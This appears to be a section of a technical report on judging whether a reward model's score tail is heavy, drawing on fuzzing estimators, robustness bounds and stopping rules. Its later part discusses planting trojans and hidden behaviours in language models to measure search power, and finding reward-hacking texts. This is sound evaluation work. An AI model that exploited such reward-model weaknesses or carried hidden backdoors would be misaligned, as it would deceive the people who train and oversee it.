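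*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies methods from ecology to fuzzing. Ecologists have spent decades developing statistical methods for judging what is missing from a sample. For example, an ecologist who nets insects in a rainforest has to estimate how many species the nets missed. In fuzzing, each input is like an insect, and its species might be the path it takes through the code.

### The Good–Turing estimate

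The most useful of these methods estimates the chance that the next input will show something new:

chance of something new ≈ number of species seen exactly once / number of inputs

Suppose a fuzzer runs 10,000 random inputs, and 8 of the paths they take appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next input takes a new path is 8/10,000, or 1 in 1,250. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher.

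The estimate can be justified by adding one more draw, for a total of 10,001 inputs. If all the draws are independent and come from one distribution, each input is equally likely to be the last. The last input's path is new exactly when it appears only once among all 10,001. The chance of this equals the expected share of inputs whose path appears only once, which the observed share approximates.

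If no input has failed so far, a failure would also be something new, so the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input fails, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes. The bound covers only failures that the tester's tools can detect and inputs that the fuzzer can generate. If a fuzzer never writes a file longer than one kilobyte, a bug that only longer files trigger doesn't affect the estimate. The search for high rewards on 133-token texts had the same limitation.

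An evaluator could apply the method to random text from a language model, after sorting the texts into kinds. An estimate of 1 in 1,250 would mean that the next text has about that chance of belonging to an unseen kind. The estimate would not limit how high or low the unseen kinds could score, because the calculation uses only counts.

### Adaptive bias

The derivation fails for a greybox fuzzer because saving an input changes the distribution of later inputs. Researchers call the resulting error adaptive bias.

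Suppose a program crashes only if its input is one particular sequence of four bytes. It checks the bytes in order and stops at the first mismatch, so each additional correct byte makes the program run new code. Random inputs would need about 4.3 billion attempts on average to crash it. A greybox fuzzer could instead keep the input with the most correct bytes so far and, on each attempt, replace one of its four bytes, chosen at random, with a random value. Each attempt then has a 1/4 × 1/256, or 1 in 1,024, chance of getting the next byte right, so the fuzzer needs only about 4,100 attempts on average to get all four.

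Once three bytes are right, the fuzzer will probably see each of the four non-crashing paths several times within a few dozen more mutations. If no path has been seen exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new path is zero. The true chance is 1 in 1,024, and the new path would be the crash. Earlier in the campaign, when no byte was right, the true chance of a crash on the next attempt was zero, and it rose as the fuzzer found the correct bytes.

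In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the discovery probability in greybox campaigns. This is the chance that the next input increases code coverage. A tester who stops when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to reach that level. They gave the first probabilistic analysis of adaptive bias and introduced two new classes of estimators to correct for it.

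Three years earlier, Böhme had reported a more favourable result from running AFL, a widely used greybox fuzzer, on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimators had reasonably low bias and high precision, and both improved as the number of inputs grew. The estimate from one campaign was also fairly representative of other campaigns of the same length.

The two findings can both be right. The 2021 analysis showed that adaptive bias shrinks as a campaign goes on, which agrees with the improvement in the earlier study. The measure of error may also matter. If the true discovery probability is 1 in 10,000, an estimate of 1 in a million has a tiny absolute error but is 100 times too low. That ratio matters to a tester with a strict risk limit and to anyone estimating the probability of an extreme score, so the 2021 result is the better guide for deciding when to stop.

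### Shuffling the record of a campaign

A tester may also want to predict how quickly a campaign will find new code if it continues. In 2024, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, developed a way to do this despite adaptive bias. The coverage rate is the expected number of new code elements in the next unit of testing. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a stretch of the campaign's record, which lists the code elements that each unit of testing covered.
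2. Shuffle the units into random order. Each element keeps its total count, but the trend over time disappears, so the result resembles a blackbox campaign.
3. Estimate the coverage rate at each point of the shuffled record, using the elements seen once and twice.
4. Repeat this for many stretches, plot the estimates against time on logarithmic scales, and extend a straight line through them.

A longer stretch gives more data, which makes the estimates less noisy, but it also adds bias because it mixes more of the fuzzer's changing behaviour. In one illustration, a stretch ending at unit 10,000 starts at about unit 630.

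Liyanage and colleagues tested the method on five programs, running thirty week-long campaigns on each. On four of the programs, its prediction error was at least ten times smaller than that of a standard ecological method that ignores adaptive bias. The new method was also significantly better on three of the five at predicting when the coverage rate would fall to a chosen target. On those three, the actual rate at the predicted time was 35% to 77% closer to the target.

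The method shuffles the full record of the search, including repeated and unproductive inputs, so it cannot be used if an evaluator keeps only the best output of each hill-climbing run.

The straight line resembles a tail estimate because it is a power law. In random testing, such a line appears when the number of code elements with probability above p grows like p^(−a) as p falls, with a between 0 and 1. The coverage rate then falls like t^(a−1) with time t. The exponent a describes how many elements there are at each level of rarity. Estimating a tail index for rewards would also require knowing how rarity relates to score, which a record of code coverage doesn't show.

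### Many new elements in one input

Good–Turing estimates can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, distinguish three quantities:

chance of a new bug ≤ chance of any new element ≤ expected number of new elements

When each input runs many code elements, the usual ratio, the number of elements seen exactly once divided by the number of runs, estimates how many new elements the next run will cover, which can exceed 1. In one example, the first run of a program covers 23 elements, so the estimate is 23. By the 99th run, only four elements have appeared exactly once, and the estimate is 0.04. The 100th run then enters a rarely used branch with about 1,000 elements. This one unusual run raises the number seen once to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21.

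The remedy is to count the runs that contain at least one such element and divide by the total number of runs. In the example, this estimate moves from 2/99 to 3/100. Lee and Böhme tested it on eight programs. Its median absolute error was a fifth of the standard estimator's, and a tester who used it to decide when to stop would have wasted about a seventh as much time. For the chance of finding a bug, its error was 10 to 100 times smaller than the standard estimator's.

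These gains were for a fixed sampling distribution. In greybox fuzzing, the new estimator reduced the error in the estimated discovery probability by up to an order of magnitude, but it doesn't remove adaptive bias. An evaluator of language models would need a similar correction, since a single strange reply can contain hundreds of unusual phrases but is still only one draw.

### How much code remains unseen

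Some testers want to estimate the total number of code elements a fuzzer could reach. This is harder than estimating the chance that the next input reaches a new element, because that chance can be close to zero even when a huge number of elements remain unseen.

Researchers have proposed waiting until the number of elements seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. From then on, if all elements are equally likely, the number seen once is an upper bound on the number unseen. They also hope that by then coverage feedback matters too little to cause much adaptive bias.

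The rule can fail badly when some elements are much rarer than others. Suppose a program has 1,000 common elements and 10,000 rare ones, each 2,000 times less likely than a common one. With random inputs, the two counts become equal at about 270. The supposed upper bound on unseen elements is then 270, but about 10,100 remain unseen. The Good–Turing estimate is still accurate, because the rare elements add little to the chance of finding something new. An evaluator looking for a heavy tail has to worry about regions like these, whose total probability is tiny.

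Testing such rules on real programs is difficult because nobody knows what is reachable. In February 2026, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues planned two tests in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*. The first will check whether estimates from greybox and blackbox fuzzers agree once the two counts are equal. The second will compare estimates with the truth on artificial programs in which every element is reachable. They warn that adaptive bias may level off or grow again during a campaign. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) also proposes artificial programs with known answers.

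Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare nine fuzzers on 18 benchmarks in *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*. They model a campaign as a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state. Here the state can include the fuzzer's memory of earlier inputs. They judge a fuzzer by how close its rate of failing inputs comes to the true bug rate. When the true bug rate is unknown, they consider how quickly the chain settles into its long-run behaviour, a speed that a tester can sometimes estimate from the data. But if a campaign has never entered a region, its data contain little evidence about how long it would take to get there.

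### Extreme values from a guided fuzzer

*Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (Baez, Frias and colleagues, 2025) did fit a tail to scores from DifFuzz, a greybox fuzzer that looks for programs whose running time could leak a secret. DifFuzz runs a program on pairs of secrets with the same public input and searches for the largest difference in the number of instructions executed, which is the score.

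In their introductory example, the program compares a 32-character password with a guess. They ran the fuzzer until the scores above a high threshold passed a test for an exponential distribution, at iteration 3,226. The largest difference by then was 69. They fitted an exponential tail to the 13 scores above the threshold of 32 and used it to predict the largest difference in later iterations.

| Further iterations | Largest difference observed | Predicted | Interval |
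| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 84 | 43.3 | 36.3 to 50.3 |
| 2,000 | 84 | 50.3 | 38.9 to 61.6 |
| 5,000 | 96 | 59.4 | 42.4 to 76.4 |
| 10,000 | 96 | 66.3 | 45.1 to 87.6 |
| 20,000 | 96 | 73.3 | 47.7 to 98.9 |

The observed maximum was above the interval in every row but the last. Baez and colleagues call the last prediction a slight overestimate because they compare the observed value with the upper end of the interval, though the central prediction was 24% too low. The fuzzer reached a difference of 84 within 1,000 iterations, whereas the fitted curve predicts a typical maximum of that size only after nearly 60,000.

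Adaptive bias would produce this pattern, since DifFuzz builds on its best inputs. But with only 13 scores from a single run, chance or the wrong tail shape could also explain it. Whatever the cause, passing the test for an exponential distribution did not make the extrapolation reliable.

For larger Java libraries, by contrast, they report no underestimates, but overestimates of 33% to 207%. The extreme-value approach outperformed simpler statistical methods in 14.3% of their comparisons and tied in 64.2%.

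Even accurate predictions would have described the fuzzer's future scores, not the tail under random inputs, which the study did not measure. The password example could not have had a truly heavy tail, because comparing 32 characters takes a bounded number of instructions.

### CLEVER and the steepest slope

Random sampling can also fail because it misses regions, as a dispute about image classifiers shows. A small change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier give the wrong answer. Attack algorithms search for the smallest such change. A successful attack proves that the classifier is vulnerable to a change of that size, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was weak.

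Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER that doesn't depend on any attack. Let g be the classifier's score for the correct class minus its score for a wrong one. The answer changes to the wrong class only if g falls below zero. If g starts at 2 and can't fall by more than 8 per unit of change in the image, then no change smaller than 2/8 = 0.25 can alter the answer. In general the safe distance is

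g / L

where L is the steepest slope of g anywhere within a chosen distance of the image.

Finding L exactly is impractical for large networks, so CLEVER estimates it. It draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the image, calculates the slope at each point and keeps the largest value from each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and uses the fitted upper endpoint as the estimate of L. This is the same idea as estimating the shortest tour from repeated runs, except that the points here are independent random draws.

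For nearly all images, a standard test found no evidence against the reverse Weibull shape. Yet for Inception-v3, a large image classifier, an existing attack succeeded with a change smaller than the supposedly safe distance on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. For two other large networks, this happened on at most 4% of images. Weng and colleagues note that the differences between the two distances for Inception-v3 were fairly small. These percentages are minimum error rates, since a stronger attack might have exposed more errors.

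### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample in which every pixel value is rounded to one of 255 levels before a vulnerable classifier receives it. The image hardly changes, so the classifier is about as easy to fool as before. But the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, and a random point almost surely lands on a flat part. Every sampled slope is therefore zero, and CLEVER rates the classifier as extremely robust.

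CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. Suppose the ramps take up one part in a trillion of each pixel's range. An image in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 150,528 pixel values in this setting. There would still be about a 93% chance that all 512,000 of CLEVER's random points miss every ramp. If they did, CLEVER would estimate the steepest slope as zero, although it would be about a trillion times that of the original classifier.

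The sample in this example is random, so no importance weight could correct the estimate. A random sample of a language model's text can miss a rare class of highly rated texts in the same way.

Goodfellow added that rounding in computer arithmetic turns every function into a step function at some scale, and that CLEVER gives no warning when vanishing gradients make its estimate wrong.

### The reply and the extension

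Weng and colleagues replied in their public code repository, huanzhang12's *CLEVER*, that the comments were "inappropriate and not applicable to our paper". CLEVER is a tool for a network's own designers, who know how the network processes its input. Weng and colleagues also rejected the argument about computer rounding. Software calculates the slopes by applying the rules of calculus to each layer, not by comparing outputs at two nearby points, where rounding could hide a difference.

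In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) then extended the method to handle a known staircase. They still round the image but leave the rounding out when they calculate the slope, which works because rounding hardly changes the image. They tested this on 100 ImageNet images with a 121-layer network, once with coarse rounding and once with JPEG compression. Average scores were 19% to 28% lower than without these steps, so neither step made the network look falsely robust.

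This answers the objection only if the designer knows that the staircase causes the flat slopes. Goodfellow had already allowed that CLEVER might work for users who could identify and remove the cause. An evaluator who searches a reward model for unknown weaknesses has a harder problem, because they have no list of regions to correct for.

### Checks against exact answers

Researchers can calculate the steepest slope of a small network exactly, and *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) compares exact values with CLEVER's estimates. On networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, CLEVER's estimate of L was on average 37% too low. An error of that size makes the safe distance look about 59% larger than it is. On networks trained on artificial data, the estimate was 28% too high.

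Taking the largest slope among random points gave values 42% and 33% too low. Fitting a distribution therefore corrected little of the underestimate on the handwritten digits and gave too high a value on the artificial data. A user without the exact answer would not have known which kind of error to expect.

Another way to avoid missing a region is to rule regions out instead of sampling them. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives an algorithm that divides the inputs into boxes, bounds a function's value in each box and discards the boxes that can't contain the maximum. It then halves the remaining boxes along every dimension and repeats. The true maximum always lies between the bounds that the algorithm reports, and these converge to it as the algorithm runs. But halving one box along n dimensions produces 2^n smaller boxes, so the algorithm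 can't handle ImageNet images, which have 150,528 dimensions.

CLEVER's record is little help in judging whether an unknown tail is heavy, because its reverse Weibull fit assumes a light tail, as do the fits to tour lengths. That assumption is correct for a network's slopes within a limited region, because those slopes have a maximum.

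## How much confidence a light-tailed verdict can carry

If an evaluator scores thousands of random outputs, runs an optimizer for hours and sees nothing extreme, the evidence for a light tail is only as strong as the chance that the sampling or the search would have exposed a heavy one. This chance follows from the sample size for random draws, but for an optimizer it is the search power, which the evaluator has to estimate by experiment.

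### No exceedances in n random draws

Suppose n independent draws from the base distribution all score at or below some level v. If each draw has probability p of scoring above v, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for new keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can rule out only death rates above 1%.

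With 30,000 draws, the bound is 1 in 10,000. For the 16,000 Llama-written texts that Starling scored, it is about 1 in 5,300. The evaluator doesn't have to choose v in advance, because the same bound holds for the share of the base distribution above the highest score in the sample.

A dangerous class of texts can easily be rarer than that. If a class with heavy-tailed scores has a total probability of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 30,000 texts misses it entirely 74% of the time. At a probability of 1 in a million, this rises to 97%.

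### Why a larger sample doesn't settle the tail

More draws lower the bound on p but give no information about how high the unseen scores go. Aliakbarpour, Biswas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate* that for any finite sample, one can construct two distributions that look the same on that sample and differ only where it has no points. The altered tails that Gösgens and colleagues considered are an example.

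The same problem affects the average score. *A More Robust t-Test* (2020) recounts Bahadur and Savage's 1956 result that independent draws can't reveal a distribution's mean without assumptions about its tails. For example, adding a class of texts with a probability of 1 in 10 million and a score of 100 million raises the average by 10, but a sample of 30,000 has only a 0.3% chance of including such a text. For a larger sample, one can make the class rarer and its score higher. Assuming a finite variance doesn't help if the variance can be arbitrarily large. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) refines the result by dividing the finite-variance distributions into nested classes and working out the best possible confidence intervals for each.

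An evaluator therefore has to assume something about the part of the tail that the sample doesn't reach. Aliakbarpour and colleagues assume that the density never rises as scores increase and that the distribution is smooth except at its far end. Their test sorts the scores into buckets that hold equal numbers of draws, then measures how quickly the buckets widen towards the top. They widen faster under a heavy tail than under an exponential one. With enough draws, the test gives the right answer at least 90% of the time.

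This guarantee covers tails whose hazard rate (the density divided by the tail function) falls noticeably over an interval that holds at least a fixed share of the probability. If that share is 1 in 100,000, the test needs a sample large enough to include many draws from the interval. The test can also classify a mixture of two exponential distributions as heavy-tailed because the mixture's hazard rate falls, even though an exponential bounds its tail.

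Confidence intervals for ξ need a similar assumption. Sasaki and Wang (2022), in *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile*, proved that an interval with correct coverage over a whole broad family of tails close to a power law can't be shorter than a constant times the worst-case bias. Their own interval adds an assumed limit on the bias to the usual margin of error. With k = 300 and a Hill estimate of 0.20, the usual 95% interval is 0.18 to 0.22. Their rule of thumb allows for a bias of 10% of ξ, which widens the interval to 0.16 to 0.24.

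In their simulations, the usual interval contained the true value far less often than it should have, while the wider one had correct coverage. But the data can't confirm that the bias is below 10%. The family also includes only positive values of ξ, so even a valid interval of this kind can't support a light-tailed verdict.

The choice of estimator can change the verdict too. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) compared two estimators that allow ξ to have any sign. The Pickands estimator gave values below zero for most choices of k on some heavy-tailed samples, so a user would have called them light. The moment estimator was more consistent. Lognormal data needed larger samples than heavy-tailed Weibull (stretched exponential) data, though ξ is zero for both.

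### From a failed search to a probability

Search can reach scores that random draws almost never contain, but a failed search is informative only if it would probably have succeeded against a heavy tail. Let π be the probability that the evaluator gave to a heavy tail before the search, and let w be the search power. If a search never raises a false alarm on a light tail, Bayes' theorem gives

P(heavy, given a failed search) = π(1 − w) / [π(1 − w) + 1 − π]

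If the prior probability of a heavy tail is π = 20%, a failed search with power 0.3 lowers it to 0.14/0.94, or about 15%. A failed search with power 0.9 lowers it to 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%.

| Search power | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 3.6% | 15% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 2.1% | 9.1% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1.0% |

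To lower the probability of a heavy tail from 20% to 1%, an evaluator needs a power of about 0.96. The same formula applies to random sampling. If the heavy tail comes from a class with a probability of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 30,000 draws has at most a 26% chance of exposing it, so a sample that doesn't expose it lowers the probability only from 20% to about 16%.

Repeating a weak search helps if its failures are independent. Ten independent searches of power 0.3 have a combined power of 0.97. But a power of 0.3 could also mean that the optimizer always finds three heavy tails in ten and can never find the other seven, in which case ten repeats would still have a power of 0.3. For example, an optimizer that can't produce long texts will miss a weakness in long texts every time.

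The starting probability is a judgement that is hard to avoid. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can conflict when an event has not yet occurred. After 30,000 draws with no exceedance, a uniform prior on p gives the next draw about a 1 in 30,000 chance of exceeding v, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1 in 60,000. The paper warns that using an upper bound as a conservative estimate can backfire in later calculations, and recommends stating an informative prior openly. For a reward model, that could mean showing the result for several starting probabilities, as the table does.

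### Planting extremes to measure search power

The most direct way to measure power is to plant a high-scoring phrase and check whether the search finds it. An evaluator could fine-tune a copy of the reward model to give a huge score to texts that contain a rare phrase, then run the search on the copy with the usual method and budget. Repeating this with many phrases gives a recovery rate, the fraction of planted phrases that the search finds.

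Security researchers have done similar experiments with backdoors (also called trojans), which are behaviours that someone trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a trigger. These experiments mostly planted triggers in language models and text classifiers, so their recovery rates don't transfer directly to reward models, but they show how much power can vary.

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target texts. As Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe, entrants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to recover the triggers for the other 80. The organizers scored two things on a scale from 0 to 1:

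- How well the submitted inputs made the model produce the target text. The winning team scored 0.987.
- How closely the submitted inputs resembled the planted triggers. The winning team scored 0.167, while sentences sampled at random from a similar distribution would score 0.14 to 0.17.

The optimizers therefore almost always found an input that worked, but it was almost never the planted one. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), looking back at the challenge, suggests that this gap grows with model size but does not test this.

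Which of the two results measures power depends on the evaluator's question. If any working input is cause for alarm, the power was close to 1. To estimate how often ordinary text sets off the behaviour, however, the evaluator needs the inputs with the highest base probabilities. A planted phrase in ordinary English may be far more probable than the string an optimizer finds, so a lower bound based on that string could be far below the tail function's true value.

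Power also depends on the optimizer. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compared two search methods, CSO and ML, on triggers planted in four language models.

| Planted trigger | Recovered by CSO | Recovered by ML |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "seriously" (one token) | 10 of 10 runs on every model | 10 of 10 runs on every model |
| "Tell me seriously" (three tokens) | 24 to 30 of 30 runs | 7 to 19 of 30 runs |
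| "Briefly" (two tokens) | 14 to 19 of 20 runs | 0 of 20 runs |

An evaluator who tested ML only on the one-token trigger would have estimated its power at close to 1. *CSO-LLM* (2026) found a similar pattern with text classifiers, where several older methods recovered a one-token trigger in some settings but did much worse than CSO on a three-token trigger.

The method used to plant a hidden behaviour also affects how hard it is to find. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models that have hidden behaviours, for testing audit methods. An automated investigator had more success with models trained on synthetic documents than with models trained on demonstrations, and stronger adversarial training made the behaviours harder to find.

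Before counting a miss, an evaluator should check that the model shows its planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models against criteria set in advance. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. Seven passed. A search that found the behaviour in all seven and in none of the others would have a recovery rate of 54% across the 13 models but 100% across those that passed.

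A recovery rate from a few plants is imprecise. Finding 14 of 20 independent plants gives a 95% interval for power of about 46% to 88%. Even if every plant is found, it takes at least 29 plants to show with 95% confidence that power is at least 90%, and 299 to show that it is at least 99%.

### Why natural extremes may be harder to find

The best evidence on this comes from software fuzzing, where researchers can compare planted bugs with natural ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 CPU-years in total, mostly on programs with planted bugs. The fuzzers found most of the planted bugs in many of the programs, but none of the 50 natural bugs already reported in the same software.

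The location of the planted bugs explains part of this. In the three programs with known natural bugs, about 85% of the planted ones were at most one step from code that the fuzzers usually reached within an hour. The planting tool follows a path that a known input takes through the program, which ensures that some input can trigger the bug but also puts it close to frequently executed code. Two natural bugs that Bundt and colleagues examined by hand were at least two functions away from such code.

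Many planted bugs also had simple triggers, such as a four-byte value that the input had to match. The fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs in day-long runs without help, and 655 when given a list of constants extracted from the program. This improvement is weak evidence about natural bugs, which usually depend on more complicated combinations of input bytes.

The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. Most of the natural bugs were visible only with a memory checker, which the experiments didn't use. Seventeen needed command-line options that the experiments left out. People had also already tested these programs heavily, so the easiest natural bugs were probably gone. Even so, an evaluator who estimated power from the planted bugs would have been far too confident about detecting the natural ones.

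A planted phrase in a reward model could be too easy to find for the same reasons. It is short, it works in every context, and training has tied it directly to the score. A natural weakness might require a certain tone over hundreds of tokens. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, a summary of a multi-year US intelligence research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts from their training data. They add that triggers can be abstract concepts or conversational contexts, and that the number of possible text inputs makes traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for large language models. Triggers planted to measure power should therefore include long, diffuse and context-dependent ones.

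Planted cases can also be harder to find than natural ones. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how to alter any model so that, under cryptographic assumptions, nobody without a secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a backdoor by accident. But the result means that no efficient search has high power against every possible heavy tail, so measured power is always power against a particular kind of planted case.

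### Restarts, other optimizers and larger budgets

An evaluator can run some checks on power without planting anything, such as restarting the search from ordinary replies, random tokens and known high-scoring texts to see whether the results differ. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, one team found that starting from a known trigger for one target made it much faster to find another target's trigger, even when the two had nothing visible in common. A search that starts only from random tokens may therefore have much less power than the same optimizer could achieve with other starting points.

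Running two different optimizers gives a rough estimate of a search's power to find unusually high-scoring text. Suppose search A finds 12 kinds of such text, search B finds 10, and 6 of these kinds are found by both. Search A found 6 of B's 10, so its power is about 0.6. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimate of power is too high if both optimizers tend to find the same easy kinds, which is likely when both follow gradients.

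The evaluator should also plot the best score against the search budget. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the search has not established an upper limit. *Patronus* (2025) found that the recovery of planted triggers tended to rise with more search iterations. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the scores have reached a limit, because a stalled hill-climber also produces one. The budget should include text length as well as iterations, since one version of the gibberish attack scored far lower when the text was cut short.

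### Unseen optima after 200 restarts

Operations researchers have a formula for judging how much a set of restarts has missed. In *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods* (1985), Boender and Rinnooy Kan considered a search that climbs to a local optimum from each of n independent random starting points. Each optimum has a region of attraction, the set of starting points from which the search ends there. The chance that a restart finds an optimum is the chance that its starting point falls in that optimum's region.

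Before the search, they treat every possible number of optima as equally likely, and every way of dividing the starting region among them as equally likely too. If n restarts reach w distinct optima, Bayes' theorem then gives

- expected number of optima: w(n − 1)/(n − w − 2)
- expected unseen share of the starting region: w(w + 1)/(n(n − 1))

Suppose n = 200 restarts reach w = 20 distinct optima. The expected total number of optima is 20 × 199/178, or about 22.4, and the expected unseen share is 420/39,800, or about 1.1%. The chance that the search has found every optimum is only about 12%, calculated as the product of (n − 1 − i)/(n − 1 + i) for i from 1 to w. The evaluator would need at least 863 restarts in total, with no new optimum after the first 200, to bring the expected number of unseen optima below one half.

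Boender and Rinnooy Kan tested four stopping rules on standard problems. On one with ten optima, three of the rules stopped the search too early. The fourth, which assigned a fixed penalty for missing any optimum, let the search run twice as long as necessary. *Stopping Rules for Box-Constrained Stochastic Global Optimization* (2007) adds three rules, including one based on how much of the search domain the runs have covered.

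The main weakness of these formulas for judging a tail is that they don't use the scores. An unseen 1% of the starting region could contain the highest score. If that score's region of attraction covers 1 in 10,000 starts, 200 restarts miss it 98% of the time. The prior also gives little weight to landscapes with a few large regions of attraction and a huge number of tiny ones.

The unseen share describes where optimization leads from a given starting distribution, so it is not a base probability either. An evaluator could start from texts that the base model writes, since the formulas work with any starting distribution, but the result would still not measure how likely the base model is to write the final texts.

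When the search is over text, restarts may rarely reach the same optimum. If 200 restarts reached 190 distinct optima, the expected total would be about 4,700 optima and the unseen share 91%. If all 200 were distinct, the formulas would give no estimate. An evaluator could group similar texts before counting, but the estimates would then depend on the grouping. Many distinct endpoints show that the search has covered little, so the formulas are most useful as a warning. Even if repeats are frequent, the search may have missed something that matters.

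### What would establish a heavy or a light tail

A heavy-tailed verdict can be based on examples, because each text the evaluator finds gives a lower bound on the tail function, and that bound holds regardless of the method or power of the search.

One high score is not enough, because what matters is how slowly improbability grows as scores rise. Suppose the base model's average score is zero and a search finds these three texts:

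| Score | Log-probability under the base model | KL divergence needed to raise the average by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −50 nats | 4.7 nats |
| 100 | −80 nats | 0.74 nats |
| 1,000 | −110 nats | 0.10 nats |

The last column gives the KL penalty for writing the text just often enough to raise the average score by 1. A finite list can't prove that the tail is heavy in the limit, because the scores might never exceed 1,000. But it does prove that the KL penalty fails in practice over this range, which is usually what the evaluator wants to know.

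A light-tailed verdict is a claim about every text, including those nobody has found. Thousands of ordinary scores and a failed search make the claim more likely to be true, but they can't establish it without an assumption about the unseen part of the tail.

The design of the score gives the strongest support for a light-tailed verdict. If the reward model's last step limits its output to between 0 and 1, or if training clips the rewards, the tail must be light. If all scores lie in a range of width R, a policy with a KL divergence of d nats can change the average score by at most R·√(d/2). With d = 0.02, this limit is 0.1 when R = 1 and 100 when R = 1,000, so a bound on the scores is useful only if the range is fairly narrow.

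Clipping rewards can remove useful incentives. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which should account for rare huge gains and losses but would have no incentive to do so if its rewards were clipped. Clipping also limits only the reward, so a policy may still favor bad texts that score at the maximum.

### What an evaluator should report

A light-tailed verdict that others can check should state five things. The table applies them to the 2024 study of Starling.

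| What to report | Why it matters | What Kwa and colleagues reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base distribution, with the number of random draws | The tail index can differ from one kind of text to another | 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat |
| Search budget, with the optimizer, starting points, text length and number of restarts | Readers need it to repeat the search or judge what it could reach | 1,000 iterations of a gradient-guided search on 133-token texts |
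| Measured power, with the kinds of plants and the number recovered | It determines how much a failed search lowers the probability of a heavy tail | No measurement |
| Base probabilities of the found inputs, with their scores | They give lower bounds on the tail function and the KL cost of exploiting each input | The log-probability and reward of the highest-scoring text |
| Range of scores to which the verdict applies | Beyond it, the verdict rests on an assumption about the tail's shape | No stated range |

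The evaluator should save every score from the random draws, separate from the searched scores, so that others can fit the tail themselves. For a greybox-style search that builds on its own finds, the evaluator also needs to save the full log, because adaptive bias makes summary counts unreliable.

The published figures support only a limited verdict on Starling. With 95% confidence, at most about 1 in 5,300 of the texts that Llama 7B-chat writes under the study's sampling conditions score above the highest of the 16,000 sampled. The distribution looks approximately normal up to that score, but its shape beyond it is an assumption. One search of unknown power found no text that would let a policy gain much reward with little KL divergence.
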